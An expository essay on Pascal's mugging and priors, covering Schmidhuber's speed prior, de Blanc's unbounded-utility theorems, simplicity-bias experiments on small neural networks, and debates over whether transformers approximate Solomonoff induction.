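The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, which is why a few dozen bits are enough to specify 3↑↑↑↑3. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior that takes running time into account. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he imagined a "Great Programmer" who simulates every possible universe with large but limited resources. This programmer would use the fastest method and would be less likely to run a computation the more resources it needed. Schmidhuber concluded that the prior probability of anything should be inversely proportional to the work needed to compute it.

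Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed a variant in which a program of L bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/t. They proved that the outputs no program can produce within T steps have a combined prior of at most 1/T. Every program for such an output runs for more than T steps, so its weight is below 2⁻ᴸ/T, and the 2⁻ᴸ terms add up to at most 1.

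Whether the speed prior stops the mugging depends on what the program has to compute. The hypothesis in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* calculates m↑↑↑m and then simulates a happy life that many times. Under the universal prior, the repetitions don't lower its weight. Under the speed prior, a program of length L that simulates N lives needs at least N steps, so its weight is at most 2⁻ᴸ/N and it adds at most 2⁻ᴸ to the expected number of lives. The total is finite for the same reason as with the combined penalty for leverage and complexity.

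The speed prior protects an agent that cares about lives the hypothesis has to simulate, but not one that treats a written number as the payoff. The agent in de Blanc's 2009 theorem, for example, cares only about its perceptions. Suppose it values seeing a certificate that credits it with 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days. A program might print the certificate in 1,000 steps, so the speed prior would divide the program's weight by only 1,000, and printing another arrow would take hardly any more time. This matters for language models, which encounter the mugger's number only as text and can read "3↑↑↑↑3" with no more computation than they need for any other string of the same length.

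A predictor that uses the speed prior can still learn well. Filan and colleagues proved this for their variant of the prior, on any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length). On these sequences, the predictor's number of errors grows only logarithmically with length. However, no program can compute their prior in polynomial time.

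A more serious objection is that the speed prior favours universes that take less computation to simulate. Suppose simulating the whole visible universe takes 10⁸⁰ times as many steps as simulating the Earth and faking the light from distant stars. The speed prior then lowers the weight of the full simulation by the equivalent of 266 bits. If the code for faking starlight adds fewer than 266 bits to the program, the fake has the higher prior, and no observation from Earth could correct this as long as the fake is perfect.

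### Hypotheses on a computable list

The speed prior gives some weight to every program, but De Blanc's theorems also fail if the agent leaves out enough hypotheses. Suppose a program can list all the agent's hypotheses as functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which returns an answer for every input in finite time. Any family with a fixed computing budget can be listed this way, by running the nth program for a set number of steps and recording a zero if it hasn't finished. Feedforward neural networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers, also qualify because each performs a fixed number of operations. A program could list such networks of every size, provided their weights have finitely many digits.

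Give fₙ a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and consider an untried action k. Let h(m) be the largest of the outcomes f₁(k), ..., fₘ(k), and assume that h has no upper limit as m grows. Now define the utility of an outcome x as

U(x) = the least m for which h(m) ≥ x.

Since fₙ(k) is one of the outcomes that h(n) takes into account, it cannot be larger than h(n), and so U(fₙ(k)) ≤ n. The expected utility of action k is therefore

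Σ 2⁻ⁿ × U(fₙ(k)) ≤ ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... = 2.

This utility function is unbounded, and a program can compute it because every function on the list finishes. De Blanc's proof doesn't apply because no such list contains every computable function. The function that returns fₙ(n) + 1 for input n is computable but differs from every function on the list. Without the missing functions, the largest payoffs grow only as fast as the computable function h, and a computable utility function can rise slowly enough to offset them.

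The function U is tailored to a single action, but a small change makes it work for every action. Let H(m) be the largest outcome that any of the first m functions gives for any of the actions 1 to m, and define U from H in the same way. The expected utility of action k is then at most k + 2. If evidence rules out some functions, the bound becomes k + 2 divided by the total weight of the remaining functions, so the expected utility is still finite.

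This doesn't help an agent that values every happy day equally. Suppose that fₙ(k) = 10ⁿ. The construction gives a utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of the payoff, rounded up, and the expected utility is exactly 2. If utility is equal to the payoff itself, the expected utility is

10/2 + 100/4 + 1,000/8 + ... = 5 + 25 + 125 + ...,

which is infinite. In this example the credence in a payoff of N is N to the power of −0.3, so the tail exponent is well below 1 even though every hypothesis is easy to compute. A limit on computation allows some unbounded utility functions to converge, but it doesn't set the tail exponent.

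### Replies that leave the tail unchanged

Hiller and Hasan keep both expected utility and the tail, and reconsider what happens if Pascal refuses. In their version, a stranger asks Pascal how he knows that one of the mugger's companions won't give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. This is the "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to a remote reward for paying, and Pascal has overlooked equally remote rewards for refusing. If the remote outcomes of paying and refusing match one for one in probability and value, Pascal can ignore them all and consider only the money.

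They do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. For example, the slight chance that a car journey will worsen the climate still counts, because driving is more likely to do harm than good and so no equal chance of benefit offsets it.

The reply faces Yudkowsky's objection that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason, given what he knows, to expect more from paying than from refusing, or the reverse. They add that the demand is evidence against the mugger, because someone with unlimited powers would probably not need Pascal's money. That is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it doesn't restore the balance. If it makes the reward for paying less probable than the reward for refusing, the vast payoff magnifies the difference, and Pascal keeps his wallet because of a tiny imbalance that the next piece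 of evidence could reverse.

Cancellation is also ambiguous when both sums are infinite. Suppose the remote rewards for paying contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + ... and those for refusing contribute the same. Pairing the terms in order gives a difference of zero. Pairing the first reward for refusing with the second for paying, the second with the third and so on leaves one reward for paying unmatched, which gives a difference of 1. Anyone who relies on cancellation therefore needs a reason to prefer one pairing, as well as equal probabilities within each pair.

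Wyeth and Hutter examined a different uncertainty in the universal prior, which arises because some programs stop producing output partway. The probabilities of the possible next observations can then add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance and using a Choquet integral to value each policy as if the missing probability went to the worst possible outcomes for that policy.

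How the agent interprets the end of the interaction can change its decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth ⅔. If the end means only that the hypothesis makes no more predictions, and the smallest possible reward is 1, the agent gets at least 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 in the worst case, so the agent should prefer it.

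Neither interpretation prevents the divergence. Even the pessimistic value can be infinite without the bound that Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition puts on utility. Pessimism about missing probability affects only programs that stop, so it doesn't affect the environments in de Blanc's 2009 proof, which keep producing perceptions forever.

### Three tests for a network's prior

For a network's prior to resemble the universal prior in the respect that matters for Pascal's mugging, it has to meet three conditions.

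**Unbounded payoffs.** The divergence requires hypotheses whose payoffs have no upper limit. For a network of fixed size, what matters in practice is whether it can represent payoffs large enough to outweigh its smallest nonzero credence. If that credence is one in a trillion, a payoff of more than a trillion times the stake is enough.

**A floor for simple claims.** A claim with a short description must keep a minimum credence that depends on the length of the description and not on the size of the payoff. Comparing round numbers with patternless ones of similar size can help distinguish a prior with this floor from other priors. With the illustrative bit counts used earlier, the universal prior makes a promise of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ days about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable as a promise of a patternless number of days near 10¹⁰⁰⁰, while a pure leverage penalty would give the two promises almost the same probability.

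**A tail exponent below 1.** One can estimate the exponent from the credences P₁ and P₂ in two payoffs N₁ and N₂:

a = log(P₁/P₂) / log(N₂/N₁).

If credence falls from one in a million for a promise of 1,000 days to one in a billion for a promise of a billion days, it falls by three orders of magnitude while the payoff grows by six, so the exponent is ½. The payoffs should have short names, because patternless numbers give an exponent of about 1 even under the universal prior. A network that gives every promise the same small credence has an exponent of 0, and it also meets the other two conditions if its payoffs are unbounded. It is then as exposed to the mugger as the universal prior is, but it would not give round numbers higher credence.

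## Sampling experiments on small networks

Researchers can measure the prior over functions directly if the network is small enough. Suppose a network takes seven binary inputs and gives one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 output bits fully describes the function the network computes. An experimenter draws random weights millions of times, counts how often each string comes up, and estimates each string's complexity by compressing it. A plot of frequency against complexity then shows whether the network favours simple functions.

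A strong bias toward simplicity would make a network's prior resemble the universal prior. Pascal's mugging also requires a lower bound on the probability of simple claims, which is harder to detect by sampling.

### The first experiments

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled a network with two hidden layers (rows of units between input and output) of 40 units each. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the sum, in this case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

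They drew up to 10 billion sets of weights. If every function had the same probability, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, almost certainly none would have come up twice. But some came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

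The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank. For the function ranked r, the law gives

P(r) = 1 / (ln(2¹²⁸) × r) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r).

This puts the most common function at about 1.1% and the rarest at about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But 10 billion draws can measure probabilities only down to about 10⁻¹⁰. The remaining 30 orders of magnitude are extrapolated, and nearly all the functions fall in that range.

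*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved an exact result for a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, the number of input combinations that give a 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of inputs.

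The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. With two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1, the four choices of sign give four different counts:

| Weights | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| −3, +1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| +3, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| +3, +1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Each choice of signs has a probability of ¼, so each count does too. The counts are also equally likely with other sizes and more inputs. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128, which is also the total probability of all the functions with exactly 64 ones.

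This is a bias towards lopsided functions, which is not quite the same as a bias towards simple ones. For example, a function that copies its last input gives the string 010101..., which is very simple but not lopsided, since half its digits are ones. When Mingard and colleagues sampled functions with the same number of ones, they found a further preference for simple strings in some cases, but they did not prove that it always occurs.

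### Networks with a stronger or weaker bias

These experiments could not show that simplicity bias makes networks learn well, because the experimenters had no way to change the bias much. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do so for their 2025 study. They kept the seven-input task but used a network with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The bias of such a network depends on the standard deviation of its random weights. When it is 1, the bias resembles that of a ReLU network. The bias is weaker at 8, where the network is in a chaotic regime and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

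Their Lempel-Ziv complexity measure scans the 128 bits in order and counts, roughly, the stretches that do not appear earlier in the string.

With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly the same, even though the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity. About 2⁸⁰ times as many functions have a complexity of 100 bits as have a complexity of 20, so each of the complex functions must be about 2⁸⁰ times less probable than each of the simple ones. P(f) therefore falls roughly like 2⁻ᴷ, the same rate as the universal prior.

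With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Suppose a function's probability fell as 2^(−K/2), where K is its complexity in bits. A function with a complexity of 100 bits would then be 2⁴⁰ times less probable than one with a complexity of 20 bits, but there would be 2⁸⁰ times as many of them. Their total probability would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as large, so random weights would hardly ever produce a simple function.

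Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better on the test than guessing. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple. It usually learned a function even simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned one that was too complex. Both did badly on very complex targets.

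In another test, the experimenters discarded every learned function more complex than a set limit. As they raised the limit above the target's complexity, the random learner made steadily more errors, but the strongly biased network was hardly affected because it rarely found complex functions.

The pattern held for image recognition. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. The networks made more mistakes when their initial weights were more widely spread or when they had more layers. At this scale the researchers could not calculate the quantities they had used for the Boolean task, so they argued from the similarity of the results.

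In their preprint, Mingard and colleagues left open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior is "superficial or profound".

### A bound from above

The experimenters summarise the link between probability and complexity as

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the complexity of the function f as estimated by compression, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived this bound for a wide class of systems that turn inputs into outputs, from the folding of RNA molecules to a model of financial trading. For a neural network, the input is a set of weights and the output is a function.

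The derivation uses the network to compress the functions it can produce. Given a short description of the network, a program can go through the finitely many settings of the weights and list every function with its probability P. A standard coding method then gives each function a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits. For example, a function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets an 11-bit codeword. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most 11 bits plus the length of the program that describes the network and decodes the codeword. So any function that random weights produce often must be simple.

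This argument works only if the network's own description is short. Dingle and colleagues illustrated this with a system that multiplies its inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix. The common outputs were simple when the matrix had a short description. With random matrix entries, some outputs were still much more common than others, but the common ones were not especially simple.

The bound also doesn't explain why a network should favour some functions over others. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019 that it implies only that a network will be biased towards simplicity if it is biased at all. They added that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that is large enough, so it remains partly unexplained why compression estimates work on small networks.

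The bound limits probability only from above, so it rules out complex functions that are common. Pascal's mugging depends on a limit from below, which keeps a simple claim from being too improbable. The universal prior has such a limit, since it gives every x a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴷ, but random weights don't guarantee one. In an extreme example, the perceptron's prior gives a probability of exactly zero to XOR, a function that takes only a few words to describe. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its outputs, 0, 1, 1, 0, are missing from the table above because no choice of weights can produce them. If each input alone gives a positive total, both together do too.

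### Simple outputs that are nonetheless rare

Less extreme cases are common. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound in all four systems they examined: a simple machine that transforms strings of bits, economic time series from the World Bank, RNA structures and random polynomial curves. They report the same pattern in nearly every system studied this way, including neural networks.

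Such outputs tend to be easy to describe but hard for the particular system to produce. Alaskandarani and Dingle converted each time series to bits, writing 1 for values above its average and 0 for values below. A block of zeros followed by a block of ones was about 1,000 times as probable as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle, though both had the same low complexity. Steady growth produces the first pattern, while the second requires an isolated crash.

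An error in the compression measure does not explain the rarity. If the measure failed to detect a pattern, it would assign a high complexity to a simple string, and the string would appear too probable for its complexity rather than too rare.

Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. When random inputs selected the pairs, the simpler output was more probable 78% to 82% of the time. When they drew pairs evenly from the list of all known outputs, accuracy fell to 63% for the bit-transforming machine, the only one of the four systems they had sampled thoroughly. The mugger chooses his claim instead of generating it from random weights, so we can infer little about it from the high accuracy among frequently sampled outputs.

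In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) found simple but rare functions in a seven-input perceptron with weights rounded to 3 bits. They also showed why such outputs seldom appear in samples. In any system of this kind, the outputs whose probabilities lie at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ + 1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 20, that is about one in 500,000.

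A fixed shortfall in probability would not stop the mugger. In the earlier example, the universal prior gave his promise of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ happy days a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷ and an expected payoff of 10⁶⁹³ days. If a network's prior put the probability 1,000 bits lower, the expected payoff would still be about 10³⁹² days. The shortfall would have to grow with the payoff to stop him. The sampling experiments don't test this, because the functions in them have no payoffs.

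Rounding the weights does set a different kind of minimum on a function's probability. A perceptron with seven 3-bit weights has 2²¹ settings. If all of them are equally likely, every function it can compute has a probability of at least 1/2²¹, or about one in 2 million. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the minimum is about 10^(−4.8 million). This minimum is the same for complex functions as for simple ones, so it isn't evidence of a universal prior. But a promise of 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) days would still be large enough to outweigh such a small probability, if the minimum applied to the hypothesis that the promise will be kept.

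### Payoffs on a finite list

There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions of seven binary inputs. If each represents a hypothesis with a finite payoff, the expected payoff is also finite. The same is true for any network of fixed size and precision.

The expected payoff can still be huge, depending on which function gets which payoff. Suppose Zipf's law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions and each function's payoff equals its rank. Every function then contributes 1/88.7 to the expected payoff, for a total of about 3.8 × 10³⁶. A function's probability is inversely proportional to its payoff in this case, so the tail exponent is 1. If the payoff is instead the square of the rank, the exponent is ½, and if it is the square root, the exponent is 2. The measured prior therefore doesn't determine a tail exponent without a rule for assigning payoffs to functions.

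### Whether training keeps the bias

Networks are trained before they are used to judge promises, so the prior over functions that comes from random weights matters only if its effects survive training. Researchers have long compared gradient descent with Bayesian updating. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed training with a fixed step size, in which the weights move towards a good solution and then bounce around it. With suitable settings, how often the weights visit each region approximates the probability that Bayes' rule would give it.

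In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the functions themselves. If the training examples contain no errors, Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every function that gets an example wrong and leaves the others in their original proportions. If one function starts out a million times as probable as another and both fit all the examples, it stays a million times as probable.

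To see whether gradient descent does the same, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each starting from different random weights. They stopped training each copy once it classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on a separate test set. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities of the same sets of answers with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches an infinitely wide network with random weights.

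The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several types of network, on tasks that included classifying film reviews and images of digits and clothing. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the tiny fraction of functions with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior over functions, rather than gradient descent, is the main source of the bias.

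In the 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues made a similar prediction for the seven-input task. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has roughly a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by this factor, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. The prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for both the strongly and the weakly biased network.

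The agreement is not perfect. Mingard and colleagues found that the choice of training method and the number of examples per step shift the probabilities slightly, and they cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences with a different approximation of the Bayesian result. The method is also limited by the number of training runs, since a million runs will probably miss any function that training finds less than once in a million. The evidence therefore shows that training preserves the bias among common functions, but the mugger's offer depends on probabilities far too small to measure this way.

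The bias also depends on the network's design, as the chaotic tanh networks show. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random weights and concluded that a preference for simplicity comes from components such as ReLU units and is not inherent in neural networks. Designers can build networks that favour complex functions instead.

### Parameter volume and program length

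One explanation for simplicity bias treats each setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Every function occupies a region of this space, and the probability that random weights produce that function depends on the region's volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested that large regions are also easier for gradient descent to find. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a related result about local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. A Bayesian sampler lands in each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for it, which depends on how well the minimum fits the data and how much volume surrounds it.

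Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes these volumes more precisely. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means that more settings come close to the best error.

In a network with two weights, v and w, each between −1 and 1, the error might be v² + w² if both weights have to be zero to get the right answer. The settings with an error below one in a million form a disc with an area of about 0.000003. If the network multiplies the weights together, only one has to be zero, and the error becomes (v × w)². The settings with an error below one in a million then form a cross with an area of about 0.03, roughly 10,000 times as large. The learning coefficient is 1 for the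 disc and ½ for the cross. Given enough data, a Bayesian learner gives more probability to the solution with the lower coefficient if both fit equally well.

This suggests a link with program length. Suppose a network computes some function whenever 100 of its weights, at 16 bits each, have particular values, whatever the values of the others. Random weights then produce the function with probability at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰, however many other weights there are. The universal prior gives a 1,600-bit program the same probability. If the essential weights count as a program, then program length does set a lower bound on the function's probability under the network's prior.

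But the length of such a program depends on what the network can do efficiently. A universal computer can repeat one short instruction a thousand times, but a feedforward network performs a fixed series of operations, so it may need a separate set of weights for each repetition. A long enough calculation, such as computing 3↑↑↑↑3 from its definition, won't fit at all. A network could still treat the written number as a symbol for something enormous, but the floor for that function would depend on how many weights this takes, not on the length of the program that calculates the number.

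Joar Skalse, a co-author of the perceptron proof, objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why the functions with low learning coefficients should be the ones that give correct answers on new data.

A small change to the seven-input network can give the largest volumes to functions with long programs. Suppose we flip the network's output wherever a patternless string of 128 bits has a 1. Every region of weights keeps its volume, but the region that used to give all zeros now gives the patternless string. The coding argument behind the simplicity-bias bound excludes this case, because the string adds 128 bits to the network's description. So a theory that draws conclusions about program length from volumes must also assume that the network itself has a short description. Even then, the coding argument shows only that a function with a large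 volume has a short program. The converse fails for XOR in a perceptron, where XOR has zero volume despite having a short program.

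## Sequence models compared with Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction applies the universal prior to prediction. Given the start of a sequence, it rules out every program whose output doesn't match and predicts the next symbol from the remaining programs, with the most weight on the shortest. Language models also predict what comes next in a text. Most are transformers, which make each prediction by combining information from the earlier text in a context window of limited length.

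Several researchers have argued that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction. If the approximation were close in the right way, it might imply a lower bound on the probability transformers give to simple claims, which the experiments with random weights could not establish.

### The case for a resemblance

The best argument for a resemblance comes from the log loss, which engineers use to train these models. If the model gave probability p to the symbol that came next, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so for a probability of 1/8 the loss is 3 bits.

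Suppose 90% of the training sequences come from a source that prints only zeros and 10% come from tosses of a fair coin. After three zeros, Bayes' rule gives a 98.6% probability that the source prints only zeros, and a 99.3% probability that the next symbol is a zero. Predicting a zero with 99.3% probability at this point minimizes the model's average loss, so training moves the model towards the Bayesian answer even without a description of the sources.

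The same reasoning works for any mixture of sources. If the sources are all the programs for a universal computer, weighted by length, the predictor with the lowest loss is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues proved versions of this result. They call two of its assumptions unrealistic: that the network can represent the ideal predictor, and that training will find it.

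Prediction is also a form of compression, which connects it with Kolmogorov complexity. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses a method called prequential coding, in which a learner trains on the first item of a dataset to encode the second, trains on both to encode the third, and so on. The code's total length, plus the length of the learner, is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A language model's loss on a text is a sum of the same kind, because the model predicts each word from the earlier ones.

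This bound is weak for a large model because the learner is so long. Ten billion 16-bit weights take 160 billion bits, while an uncompressed page of text takes only about 24,000. Like the bound for random weights, this bound also does not rule out that the learner predicts some simple texts badly.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023) report that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, both after training and with random initial weights. They argue that real-world data also tend to have low complexity, which would explain why one kind of network can do well on so many problems. But these samples, like those from random weights, don't show how improbable the rare sequences are.

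### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how close training can bring a network to Solomonoff induction. They designed a programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs in it, and trained networks to predict the outputs. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols.

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the experimenters chose a sampling method that made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that this kind of change does no harm in theory, because the resulting prior is still the universal prior of some other machine, as long as every program keeps some chance of selection and mild technical conditions hold.

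"Learning Universal Predictors" trained five types of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences per run. One was the transformer, and the other four were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The recurrent networks included the widely used LSTM and two designs with an external memory.

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction, so the experiment compared the networks with a looser benchmark, the length of a tidied-up version of the program that had produced each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this benchmark, and larger networks did better. This is impressive because the networks were not given the programs. But the benchmark counts only one program that produces each sequence, rather than all of them, as Solomonoff induction does. If a million different 50-bit programs print the same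 sequence, the benchmark is 50 bits but the loss of Solomonoff induction is only about 30. A network with a loss of 45 bits would beat the benchmark and still be 15 bits worse than Solomonoff induction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a sharper test by training networks on sources for which the best possible predictor is known. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the most recent bits. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm predicts the next bit optimally by averaging over all the possible rules. The largest transformer matched this algorithm, and the largest LSTM came close. So networks can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture, at least over a limited family of hypotheses.

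The experimenters also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could predict other kinds of data. Transformers improved the most on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs improved the most on the sources with variable memory.

Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes this to how the transformers encoded each symbol's position. If so, the failure comes from one design choice and is not evidence of a general limit.

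Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal predictors. Even a network that matched its training distribution perfectly would give no weight to programs that need more than 1,000 steps. It would give some weight to programs that print a very large number in a short notation, but the experiment attached no payoffs to the programs' outputs.

### Attempts at a formal link

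*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) hypothesizes that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of sequence prediction, and lists evidence for and against this.

In its favour, Young and Witbrock cite proofs that neural networks can carry out any computation. One recurrent network needs only 1,058 neurons to do so, though unlimited memory would require numbers of unlimited precision. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a network with random weights contains small subnetworks that could do as well as the whole network if trained alone. They infer that a random network contains something close to every program, and that training increases the influence of the useful ones. Their inference goes well beyond the lottery ticket experiments, which covered only the tasks researchers trained networks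 to do.

They also suggest that one could build a mixture of programs by averaging the weights of networks that each run one program. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by v and then by w returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network with weights of 0, which always returns 0, while averaging their predictions would return the input.

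Young and Witbrock cite experiments that count against their hypothesis. The transformers in these experiments generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. Young and Witbrock therefore suggest, as a fallback, that transformers resemble mixtures of machines simpler than universal computers. De Blanc's theorems would not apply to such a mixture if a program could list its hypotheses, but the mixture's tail exponent could still be below 1.

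Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove the link. They use a language model to compress a text x, and then count the programs that decompress it and generate a continuation. Adding up 2 to the power of minus the length of each program gives a prior based on the network, M̄(x). The universal prior M(x) adds up the same quantity over all programs, including these, so

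M̄(x) ≤ M(x).

The inequality is correct, but it gives another upper bound. A lower bound on the probability of simple claims would require M̄(x) to be at least some fixed fraction of M(x).

Wan and Mei also state that M̄ approaches M as the training loss falls. They argue that a lower loss shortens the compressed text and so raises M̄. This shows that M̄ moves toward M, but not how close it gets. For example, a short program can print a million digits of pi, so M gives them a probability of perhaps 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A network that finds no pattern in the digits needs about 3.3 million bits to encode them, which puts M̄ near 2 to the power of −3.3 million.

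Wan and Mei's other theorem is that the network's next-word probabilities approximate Solomonoff's. The derivation shows that predictions from M̄ roughly match the network's, which is unsurprising because they built M̄ from the network. A similar prior built from a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability would also reproduce that predictor's predictions. The rest of the argument depends on M̄ being close to M.

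Wan and Mei also tested few-shot prompting, in which a model sees some solved examples before a new problem. Across four models and three text-classification tasks, choosing examples on which the model had been least confident always led to higher accuracy than choosing those on which it had been most confident, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. They derived this strategy from their theory, but a model could benefit from seeing its likely mistakes corrected whether or not it resembles Solomonoff induction.

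Two 2026 papers continue the dispute. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, and says that Solomonoff's convergence guarantee doesn't automatically extend to computable predictors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* uses its title to reject the comparison.

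### Why every predictor counts as an approximation

Wan and Mei avoid counting the network's billions of weights as part of each program by building them into the universal computer. This is mathematically allowed because any universal computer can serve as the reference machine. Sterkenburg relies on the same freedom to conclude that every actual prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal computer that runs only that predictor up to some limit on time or program length, and runs every other program only beyond it. With that limit in place, Solomonoff's method on this computer is identical to the chosen predictor, even if that predictor always expects the opposite of the last bit.

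Sterkenburg also objects that an approximation loses the appeal of Solomonoff induction, which is that it converges to the correct probabilities for any source that a program can simulate. He proves that no computable predictor can do this.

He notes that this creates a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer and that no program can compute it. Defenders reply that enough data will bring the versions for different computers into agreement, and that a program can approximate the prior. But two computable approximations need not come to agree. Each rules out some computable patterns, and if these patterns differ, their predictions may move further apart given more of the same data.

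The mugger's offer makes the problem worse because he wants an answer before much data can arrive. Under the exact universal prior, the choice of computer changes each credence by at most a fixed factor. A bigger promise can outweigh that factor, so the choice doesn't matter to his strategy. This bound isn't guaranteed for approximations, so two networks could both approximate Solomonoff induction and still have different tail exponents.

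### Domination

The convergence of Solomonoff induction follows from a property called domination. A predictor ρ dominates another predictor ν if there is a constant c above zero such that

ρ(x) ≥ c × ν(x)

for every sequence x. If c is 2⁻²⁰⁰, then ρ's total loss is never more than 200 bits above ν's, even on a sequence of a trillion symbols. The universal prior dominates every computable predictor, with a constant of roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of that predictor's shortest program. Sterkenburg argues that domination, not the preference for simplicity, is what makes the method reliable. Solomonoff's construction isn't the only one with this property, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out.

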